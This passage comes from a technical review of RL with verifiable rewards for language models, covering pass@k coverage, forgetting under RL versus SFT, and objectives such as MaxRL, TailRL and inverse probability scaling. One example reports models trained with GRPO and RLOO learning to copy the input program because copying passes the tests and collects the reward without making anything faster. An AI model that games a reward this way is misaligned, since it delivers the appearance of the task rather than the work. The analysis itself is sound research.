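Sampling noise may not be the whole explanation. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu argues that raising pass@1 can reduce coverage even when training uses exact averages. In Liu's theoretical model, every prompt draws on the same list of strategies, each strategy solves each problem with a fixed probability, and training can only shift probability towards strategies that succeed more often across all the problems.

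Suppose strategy S solves 80 problems out of 100 and strategy T solves the other 20. The base model uses T 10% of the time, and training lowers that to 0.1%:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T used 10% of the time | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| T used 0.1% of the time | 80% | 80% | 85% |

Tuning raises pass@1 because S works on more problems than T. The tuned model almost never solves the 20 problems that need T, and the base model solves more problems when each model gets two or more attempts.

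Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem, because the strategies' probabilities sum to one and so some strategy must become less likely. The base model overtakes the tuned model at large k if, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. If a popular strategy also solves those problems, the pass@k curves need not cross. And if one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, the model can concentrate on it without lowering its success rate on any problem.

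Liu also proves that the reversal cannot happen if each prompt has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient of a 0/1 reward. This supports the view that updates from other prompts cause much of the reversal.

However, the theorem assumes that the strategies' success rates never change, so the model cannot learn to carry out a strategy better. This is a large gap, because Liu's conclusion that RL cannot widen what a model can solve depends on that assumption.

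*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable problems makes individual steps more reliable, which brings longer problems within reach. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The pass@256 for that problem rises from 18% to nearly 100% without the model learning any new strategy.

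### Twenty released models

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released RL models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang drew eight answers to each physics and mathematics problem at several limits on length and split every change in pass@1 into three parts:

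- Finishing is the part due to reaching an answer before the limit.
- Reliability is the part due to being right more often once finished.
- Reach is what the RL model scores on problems where all eight of the starting model's answers were finished and wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

Finishing made up 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At the limit each model was trained with, the average gain on physics was 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets.

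The subtraction matters because eight samples can easily miss a problem that a model sometimes solves. On the main physics set, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, only the RL model solved the problem in 392 cases, and only the starting model did in 457. Yang checked 121 of the cases where only the RL model had succeeded. The starting model solved 87 of these problems when given 56 more attempts. In another 22, the difference disappeared when both models answered again, and in nine the answers differed only in form. The remaining three were real successes for the RL model alone.

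Yang's results are good evidence that the RL models seldom solved entirely new problems, but much weaker evidence about whether they lost rare answers. Eight samples usually miss a correct answer that has a probability of 1%, so a model could lose many such answers without any visible effect. Also, in two thirds of the cases where only one model solved the problem, whichever model that was, the other had at least one answer cut off by the length limit.

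### When the RL model stays ahead

The clearest counterexample comes from formal verification. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a description of a programming problem into a formal specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct. The specifications are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples, then gave it a single pass of RL over 13,637 tasks.

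On 300 test problems, RL raised the SFT model's pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%, and the RL model scored higher at every k. At k = 256, it reached 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model. The RL model's pass rate with eight attempts (88.2%) was higher than the SFT model's with 256. Within 256 attempts, 33 problems were solved only by the RL model and one only by the SFT model.

This compares the RL model with the SFT model, not with the original Qwen3.8-27B, for which Wang and colleagues report no results beyond pass@4. If SFT had narrowed the range of answers the model produced, the SFT model would have been easier for RL to beat, although SFT did raise pass@4 from 14.3% to 40.7%. The SFT model also gained 2.7 points when attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so it might come closer to the RL model with thousands of attempts. Acceptance depended partly on judgements by other language models,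 which also helped set the reward, so lenient judging could explain some of the gain. But experts found 90 of 100 accepted specifications correct, too many for leniency to explain most of it.

The reward was graded instead of the usual 0 or 1. A specification earned 0.1 if it failed to compile, 0.2 if it compiled but failed its tests, and 1 if it met every requirement, with other values for other kinds of failure. In 37% of the groups for this task, no response met every requirement. The model would have learned nothing from those groups with a 0/1 reward, but the graded reward still varied in 88% of them. In this situation, a model can approach a rare success through partial improvements.

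Much of what the model learned, such as how to make fewer errors in Lean, also improved its chances on every problem, as in the account of more reliable steps. The training tasks included writing and repairing programs as well as specifications, and across all of them the share of outputs that failed to compile fell from 49.0% early in the run to 15.5% at the end.

The other main piece of contrary evidence is ProRL, a recipe for very long training runs in which the reference model is reset. Its developers report that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it does so most where the starting model is weak. Yang tested a later model, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science problems. On physics, at the model's own limit of 8,000 tokens, its gain came entirely from finishing more answers. However, of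 the 144 solo successes checked across all the models, Yang judged five to be real physics, and two of those were from ProRL v2.

Yang's definition of reach is strict because it excludes a problem if even one of the starting model's eight answers was cut off. Counting those problems as unsolved by the starting model would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, while the models whose starting points were rarely cut off would stay at 1.9 or below. So the case for ProRL depends a good deal on whether an unfinished answer shows that the starting model couldn't solve the problem.

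### What separates the cases

| Test and training | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | k | Pass@k before | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, GRPO (Zhou) | 10.2 | 25.1 | 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| MATH500, GRPO (Zhou) | 34.5 | 74.1 | 256 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| MATH500, GRPO (Yuan and colleagues) | 64.5 | 77.5 | 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO (Yuan and colleagues) | 7.4 | 10.8 | 256 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
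| Lean specifications, graded reward (Wang and colleagues) | 18.7 | 65.7 | 256 | 85.7 | 96.3 |

A low starting pass@1 does not predict whether coverage will shrink or grow. The models started lower on Omni-MATH and AIME, where coverage shrank, than on Lean specifications, where it grew. What the model lacks at the start may matter more. Qwen2.5 models already know a lot of mathematics, and many of their failures on these problems come from picking the wrong approach. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B wrote an acceptable Lean specification only 4.5% of the time, and many of its later failures came from not knowing the language well. Reward training can correct a weakness that affects every problem without having to give up one approach for another.

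Whether a task is mathematics or programming is also a poor guide, because Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross in both. The reward may matter more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if none of a model's samples for a problem are correct, there is no solution to reinforce, yet the model would have to learn from these problems to solve ones it currently can't. Ways around this include a graded reward and a curriculum that leads up to the hard problems.

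Repeated passes over the same mathematics problems reduced coverage in the 20-epoch run, and Zhou's early-stopping test suggests the same effect. Across 16 of the released models, however, Yang found almost no correlation (0.13) between the number of training steps and reach. More steps on new and varied tasks may have a quite different effect from more steps on the same few thousand problems, but the released models differ in too many other ways to show whether this is so. One could test this directly by training copies of one model for the same number of steps on either repeated or fresh problems, with either a 0/1 or a graded reward, and measuring pass@k for k up to several hundred.

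### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k at large k is also less sensitive to rare answers than it looks. Yue, Zhou, Yuan, Wang and their colleagues all sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Temperature 0.6 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to sum to 1, which favours likely tokens. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and discards the rest.

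Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The temperature changes these to about 0.993 and 0.007, and top-p then removes the rarer one, so it is never sampled. With two options, top-p keeps the rarer one only if its original probability is at least about 15%. A method whose first token falls from 16% to 14% would therefore disappear from the test, while a fall from 5% to one in a million would not change the score. Some measured losses may therefore reflect smaller changes in the model than they appear to, and the tests miss other losses completely.

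Even with unrestricted sampling, pass@k counts solved problems, not different solutions, so it would barely change if the model lost B in the three-response example. Other measures suggest that reward training makes solutions more uniform. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's responses to a prompt become more structurally similar if the prompt was used in its RLVR training. The effect is consistent enough to identify training prompts from sampled responses, without access to the model's probabilities.

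Open-ended writing has no set of problems to solve, so researchers have to measure variety directly. In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO left the number of distinct responses to a creative prompt almost unchanged but made their meanings about 12% less diverse.

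## Why does reward training forget other tasks less than likelihood training?

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In most experiments, reward training causes less forgetting than likelihood training. After RL on a new task, models usually do about as well on other tasks as before, but after SFT they often do much worse. The formulas alone would suggest the opposite, because reward training barely penalises the loss of a valid output, while NLL penalises it without limit.

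In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests. SFT used correct responses written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. RL was GRPO with a 0/1 reward. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two largest models:

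| Model and training task | SFT, trained task | SFT, other tasks | GRPO, trained task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
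| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, so it did not forget less simply because it learned less.

Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT, which trains on correct responses that the starting model wrote. Models trained this way forgot heavily too. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 with ordinary SFT and 0.3 with GRPO.

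### A policy with two peaks

To explain the gap, Chen and colleagues simulated a policy whose outputs are numbers on a line. The ideal policy has an old peak at −3, which represents existing knowledge, and a new peak at 3.5, which represents the new task. They stopped training once the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

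If the policy is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak, it has to leave that peak to reach the new one. Forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak and reverse KL lost 0.70, which is the order you would expect from their usual labels, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL.

But reverse KL forgot less than forward KL when the policy had two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old curve largely intact. Forward KL stretched the spare curve towards the new data and moved weight to it from the old curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. A language model is probably more like the two-peaked policy, because it already has many kinds of behaviour. However, reverse KL also began to forget when the spare curve started further from the new peak.

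Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out why forward KL takes weight from the old curve. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to its old behaviour. If the new data never look like the old behaviour, the loss contains the term

ln(1 / (1 − w))

which is lowest at w = 0. The push on the logit of w is −w. This is the SFT push d − p again, with d = 0, so NLL pushes hardest against whichever absent behaviour is most common.

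They also prove that reverse KL keeps the old behaviour at its proper share. But their SFT target is the new data alone, while their RL target is a mixture that already includes the old behaviour. If the targets were the same, the direction of the KL would not change the final share. Reverse KL towards the new data alone is also lowest at w = 0, and forward KL settles at w = λ if old examples make up a share λ of the training data. Their theorem therefore shows the benefit of including the old behaviour in the target more than the benefit of reverse KL.

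### Fresh samples

Chen and colleagues tested whether RL forgets less because of the KL penalty to the base model, which makes the old behaviour part of the training target. They ran GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and with none. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, without a baseline. The models then learned much less on some tasks (7.5 points instead of 60.4 for Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown) but forgot roughly as little as with GRPO, again except for Llama on IFEval, where it lost 7.7 points.

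With 0/1 rewards and no baseline, REINFORCE trains only on correct responses that the current model has just written. Self-SFT also trains on correct responses, but the starting model wrote them all before training began. The most obvious remaining difference is how recent the responses are. Chen and colleagues therefore tried Iterative-SFT, which generates new responses at the start of each epoch. In two Qwen models, it matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU with little or no forgetting. So responses that are an epoch old can be recent enough to limit forgetting, and generating them once per epoch is much more efficient than sampling at every step.

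*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether RL forgets less because it also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and reached a similar conclusion. The paper compared four methods of training a model on chemistry questions. REINFORCE on correct samples alone preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, which also learns from wrong samples. SimPO, which lowers the probability of wrong answers but takes all its answers from a fixed dataset, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

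### Distance from the base model

The main claim of *RL's Razor* is that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. None of the RL runs had a KL penalty. At the best trade-offs from each method, RL models kept more of their old abilities than likelihood-trained models with the same level of new skill.

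They then built a problem small enough for about 500 training runs per method. A small network first learned to recognise pictures of clothing and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. A label was correct if it had the same parity as the digit, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Fine-tuning used only the digits. RL rewarded every correct label, while the SFT data followed an arbitrary rule, such as labelling every even digit 0.

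The network's loss of accuracy on clothing closely followed KL(base || fine-tuned) measured on the digits, with a single curve explaining 96% of the variation across all methods. Measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

If this account is right, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the model close to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by drawing labels from the base network's distribution, restricted to the correct parity. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL.

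The three-response example shows why RL tends to stay close to the base model. Any mixture of A and B earns full reward. The mixture with the smallest KL(model || base) keeps the base model's 600-to-1 ratio of A to B and is 0.51 nats away. SFT on the example data ends 0.63 nats away, at 95% A and 5% B. If the teacher had always written B, SFT would end 6.9 nats away and earn the same reward.

Sampling from a model and discarding the wrong responses gives the full-reward distribution nearest to the model's own, and each REINFORCE step moves the model towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeatedly filtering samples and fitting the model to them leads to the closest full-reward policy the model can represent. The proof requires each fit to be exact, or the errors to add up to a finite total. It also requires a family of policies with a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally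 lack.

Ordinary gradient steps break the condition on errors even in the three-response example. The probability of the wrong answer, C, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so the errors add up without limit and B keeps getting rarer relative to A. A model that drops B and always answers A is only 0.0017 nats further from the base model than the closest full-reward policy. RL can therefore lose a rare correct answer while staying almost as close to the base model, by this measure, as a full-reward policy can be.

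Later tests of the link between KL and forgetting gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their smaller models, but in some comparisons the method with the higher KL forgot less. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while ordinary SFT produced a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9. Self-SFT fits poorly with *RL's Razor* more generally, because it trains on the base model's own correct responses, the kind of data that worked best in the digit experiment.

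*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting increased with KL on one dataset but often decreased as KL rose on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model kept more old skills than an SFT model despite a larger KL from the base model. However, they measured KL on the old tasks and started the RL run from the SFT model, so this does not directly test the original claim.

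### How much of the gap is the learning rate?

The most serious challenge to these results comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They reran four of the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*, first with the learning rates in the released training script and then with SFT learning rates five or ten times lower and smaller batches. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others:

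| Model and training task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any change to the data or the loss. GRPO still retained more in the 1-billion-parameter model, even though Joshi and colleagues did not retune it. They left out Countdown because the released SFT examples contained no written reasoning. The missing reasoning may also explain part of the large SFT losses on Countdown, since the examples would have taught the model to answer without working through the problem.

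Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but with Self-SFT. This reduced forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which combines fresh samples with forward KL. The model writes a response, and a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer acts as the teacher. Training minimises the forward KL from the teacher to the model at each token. With good settings, SFT and SDFT gave similar results on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3, among settings that lowered scores on other abilities by at most 3 points. Fresh samples therefore seem to help when a task requires a large change, even without reverse KL. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, though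 it still caused severe forgetting at the highest ones.

At those rates, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form responses and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a loss of the ability to write a usable response.

Large updates on particular tokens may cause some of the forgetting. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) skipped tokens in the training data to which the model assigned low probability while confidently predicting a different token. This nearly eliminated forgetting in their tests. A model rarely generates such tokens itself, so RL rarely trains on them.

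The logarithm does not seem to fully explain the forgetting, because switching to the linear loss did not reliably reduce it. After training on mathematics, three models lost 4.6, 3.2 and 6.0 points on general tests with NLL, and 3.0, 4.1 and 8.4 with the linear loss. With EAFT, Diao and colleagues' method, they lost 1.0, 1.1 and 3.9. Changing the score while still training on fixed data is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting.

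### Retention and coverage

NLL's penalty protects only the outputs in the new dataset, not the model's old skills, and it takes probability away from all other outputs. If a model has ten equally likely correct ways to answer a prompt and the teacher always uses one of them, SFT raises that answer's logit by 0.9 and lowers the other nine by 0.1 each. RL leaves all ten logits unchanged because the answers earn the same reward.

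All prompts share the same network, so training that changes the model's wording on one task can affect another. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple classifier. Even when every demonstration is correct, fitting their style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and undo earlier learning.

Because RL tends to leave a model alone when rewards are equal, it spares other tasks from unnecessary changes but also fails to make a rare correct answer more likely on the prompts it trains on. NLL protects old skills if the dataset contains examples of them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, even at a high learning rate.

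Retention also differs from coverage. Retention is usually measured as the average score on other tasks with one attempt per question. Suppose a model almost always solves 70 of 100 questions on another task and solves each of the remaining 30 one time in fifty. Its expected score is 70.6%. If training removes those small chances, the score falls to 70%, which looks like near-perfect retention, but coverage, measured by pass@256, falls from 99.8% to 70%. The retention experiments could not have detected such a loss.

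In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. One-attempt accuracy on mathematics rose, but pass@1024 often fell. In a sample of 240 questions from six test sets, the average number of distinct solution methods per question in Qwen's responses fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

On other tasks, the same training data often moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions. Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet, a puzzle outside the training data, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. SFT generally caused more forgetting than RL, but its learning rate was 50 times higher, so Joshi and colleagues' objection also applies here. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) likewise found that models trained for reasoning, some of them with RL, often did worse than their base models at perceiving details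 in images.

In Cheng and colleagues' theory of when RL forgets, RL favours strategies that work on many of the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar prompts in other tasks. If another task needs a strategy that training has made rare, performance on that task falls. Loss of coverage on the trained task can therefore cause forgetting on another. This probably happened to the Qwen models that stopped writing Python code during reward training and then did worse on science questions.

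## Which changes to reward training keep rare valid outputs?

Reward training loses rare correct answers in two situations. In the first, every correct answer to a prompt is rare, so the model almost never answers correctly. In the second, the model already answers correctly with a common response, such as A in the three-response example, and only the rare alternative B disappears. A new objective can fix the first problem without fixing the second.

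### Maximising the logarithm of the pass rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of a prompt's pass rate, P, instead of P itself. The slope of ln P is 1/P, so a small gain in pass rate on a prompt where P is 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as it does under standard RL.

The power series of the logarithm connects this objective to pass@k:

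ln P = −[(1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − P)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients of both sides gives

∇ln P = ∇pass@1 + ∇pass@2 / 2 + ∇pass@3 / 3 + …

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. The slope of pass@k with respect to P is k(1 − P)^(k−1), so after division by k each term contributes (1 − P)^(k−1). On a hard prompt this stays close to 1 for many values of k, which means that RL throws away most of the sum. Stopping after T terms gives ∇P a weight of

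(1 − (1 − P)^T) / P

This is 1 for T = 1, as in RL, and approaches 1/P as T grows.

A one-line change to REINFORCE is enough to estimate the T-term version. For each group of N samples, REINFORCE sums ∇log p(y) over the correct responses and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K, the number of correct responses, and skips the group if K is zero. When a group contains at least one correct response, the resulting average has an expected value of ∇P / P. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N, so the expected update is the product of the two, which equals ∇P times the weight above with T = N. Larger groups therefore bring MaxRL closer to full likelihood training, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

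These are the weights that different objectives give to ∇P:

| Pass rate | RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The GRPO column assumes very large groups. With 16 samples and a pass rate of 0.01, GRPO's average weight is only about 3.7, because the standard deviation of any group that contains a success is much larger than the true value. The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts the group's average reward, which reduces the number of terms from 16 to 15 and the weight to 14. GRPO also gives a large weight to prompts that the model almost always solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this may contribute to falling pass@k when a dataset contains many easy prompts.

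MaxRL still learns nothing from a group without a correct response. At a pass rate of 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 have no correct response, so the large average weight comes entirely from the other 15%. A lone success in a group of 16 gets 16 times the weight it would get in REINFORCE, which makes the updates noisier and amplifies lucky guesses that pass the checker.

Groups with no correct response are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and groups of 16. Nearly 45% of groups had no correct response early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. Their method, LENS, gives each wrong answer a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in it, so rewards vary even in these groups. LENS gave higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH, mainly on the harder problems. But making a confident wrong answer less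 likely makes all other answers more likely, right or wrong, so the penalty helps the model find a correct answer only indirectly.

### From image labels to Qwen3

The first test of MaxRL used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, because an image classifier gives a probability for every label, which makes exact likelihood training possible. In the RL versions, the classifier sampled a label and received a reward of 1 if it was correct. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from the low initial pass rate, even with very large groups of samples. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training.

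The second test trained a transformer with about three million parameters on a million different mazes, for 9,000 steps of 256 mazes each. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze outperformed RLOO with 128 at every k tested, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. After training with GRPO or RLOO, pass@k was almost the same as pass@1, so more attempts at a maze hardly helped. Overtraining on the same prompts can't be the cause, because the training mazes never repeated.

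A third experiment did repeat its prompts, training SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten epochs, while their pass@k fell far below the starting model's. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at about 30 epochs and kept improving. Its pass@k was above the starting model's for much of the run.

The most relevant results come from training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 on four test sets. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. GRPO showed the usual decline at large k. The MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO's success rate over many attempts, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the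 correct one.

These gains fit the theory, because pass@k at large k depends mostly on prompts with low pass rates. The training records also fit the theory, since GRPO and RLOO pushed pass rates towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad range of pass rates and produced at least one correct response on more of the training prompts.

### Extending the logarithm to graded rewards

MaxRL needs a reward of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a pass mark. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises the average over all pass marks τ of

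ln (chance that a response's reward exceeds τ)

With only 0/1 rewards, every pass mark defines the same event and the objective reduces to MaxRL.

TailRL estimates the gradient by dividing one unit of credit at each pass mark equally among the responses that exceed it. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. All four share the credit for pass marks below 0.2, which gives them 0.05 each. Only the last response exceeds the marks between 0.2 and 1, so it gets the remaining 0.8, for a total of 0.85. The best response has 17 times the weight of each of the others, compared with 5 times in REINFORCE.

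The difference was clearest in a task that involved rewriting slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward for a correct rewrite was its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1. At the start, 74% of Qwen3-1.7B's rewrites were wrong, 24% were correct but no faster, and 2% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO soon trained the model to copy the input. More than 98% of its outputs then passed the tests, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the input. With TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times faster on average.

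TailRL's average reward was nearly three times what copying earns, so copying was a poor policy even judged by expected reward. GRPO and RLOO had got stuck on copying, much as the small network in Arora and colleagues' maze task got stuck on the safe square. However, fewer of TailRL's individual programs were correct, so it suits a developer who can test many candidates better than one who needs a single reliable answer.

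Three other tests gave similar results. On mazes with partial credit for progress, TailRL learned even when the starting model almost never found a shortest path (in the worst case, once in 10,000 attempts), while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably. The gap narrowed with better starting models. When the task was to click the right place in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt. To match RLOO's success with 1,024 attempts, TailRL needed 8 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter one. When the task was to draw a box around an object in a photograph, TailRL with 16 samples per image did better than GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

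### One logarithm for all correct answers

MaxRL does not protect B. It takes the logarithm of total success, which is 0.601 in the three-response example, so every push is divided by 0.601. B's push rises from 0.0004 to 0.0007 and A's from 0.239 to 0.398, so A's is still 600 times as large. MaxRL would push hard on B only if A were wrong.

Training to maximise pass@k for a chosen k multiplies ∇P by k(1 − P)^(k−1). For k = 8, this weight is about 7.5 at a pass rate of 0.01 but only 0.013 at 0.601, the example prompt's pass rate, so training almost stops on that prompt. Like SELF's rule of skipping solved prompts, this protects B only from updates on its own prompt.

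Pass@k training can also be noisy. The estimator in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* never gives a response a negative score. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, subtract a baseline that makes each group's scores sum to zero. The baseline cut gradient variance by 77% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average pass@256 on five mathematics sets improved by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

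### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

An objective has to treat the answers to a prompt separately to keep several of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its probability. The model samples answer B one time in a thousand, but each B now gets a reward of 1,000, so B's average contribution no longer depends on how rare it is.

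If the probabilities are exact, the average push on the logit of answer k is

r(k) − p(k) · Σ r(y)

where the sum runs over all distinct answers. In the example the sum is 2:

| Response | RL | MaxRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and common | +0.239 | +0.398 | −0.200 |
| B, correct and rare | +0.0004 | +0.0007 | +0.998 |
| C, wrong | −0.240 | −0.399 | −0.798 |

The last column is twice the SFT push, d − p, for a dataset that is half A and half B. The scaling turns reward training into likelihood training on an imaginary dataset in which each answer's share is proportional to its reward. The pushes become zero when the model's probabilities match those shares, so A and B end up equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues' rescaled rewards lead to nearly the same result in this example, but they use the base model's probabilities.

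In practice, the method estimates an answer's probability from its share of the current group. In a group of eight with five As, one B and two Cs, each A earns 8/5 = 1.6 and the single B earns 8, so A and B get the same total credit. Ordinary GRPO makes no update from a group of seven As and one B, because all eight responses are correct and get the same reward. With the scaling, B earns more than each A, so training continues to raise B's probability even when no wrong answers remain.

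But B gets no reward from a group that doesn't contain it. With groups of eight and no baseline or normalisation, B's average push is about 0.007. That is 17 times its push under RL but about 140 times less than the exact formula gives, and A's push is still 0.395. B's probability would therefore keep falling relative to A's at first. It would begin to catch up only after C had become rare, and only if the model still sampled B occasionally.

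The method did well on tasks where the valid answers were not so rare. HypoSpace is a set of puzzles with several valid answers each, and its main measure is the share of valid answers that a model finds over many samples:

| HypoSpace task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental results | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
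| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In molecular design with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the scaled version of REINVENT found 7,371 unique molecules that scored at least 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the original. At a threshold of 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for the original.

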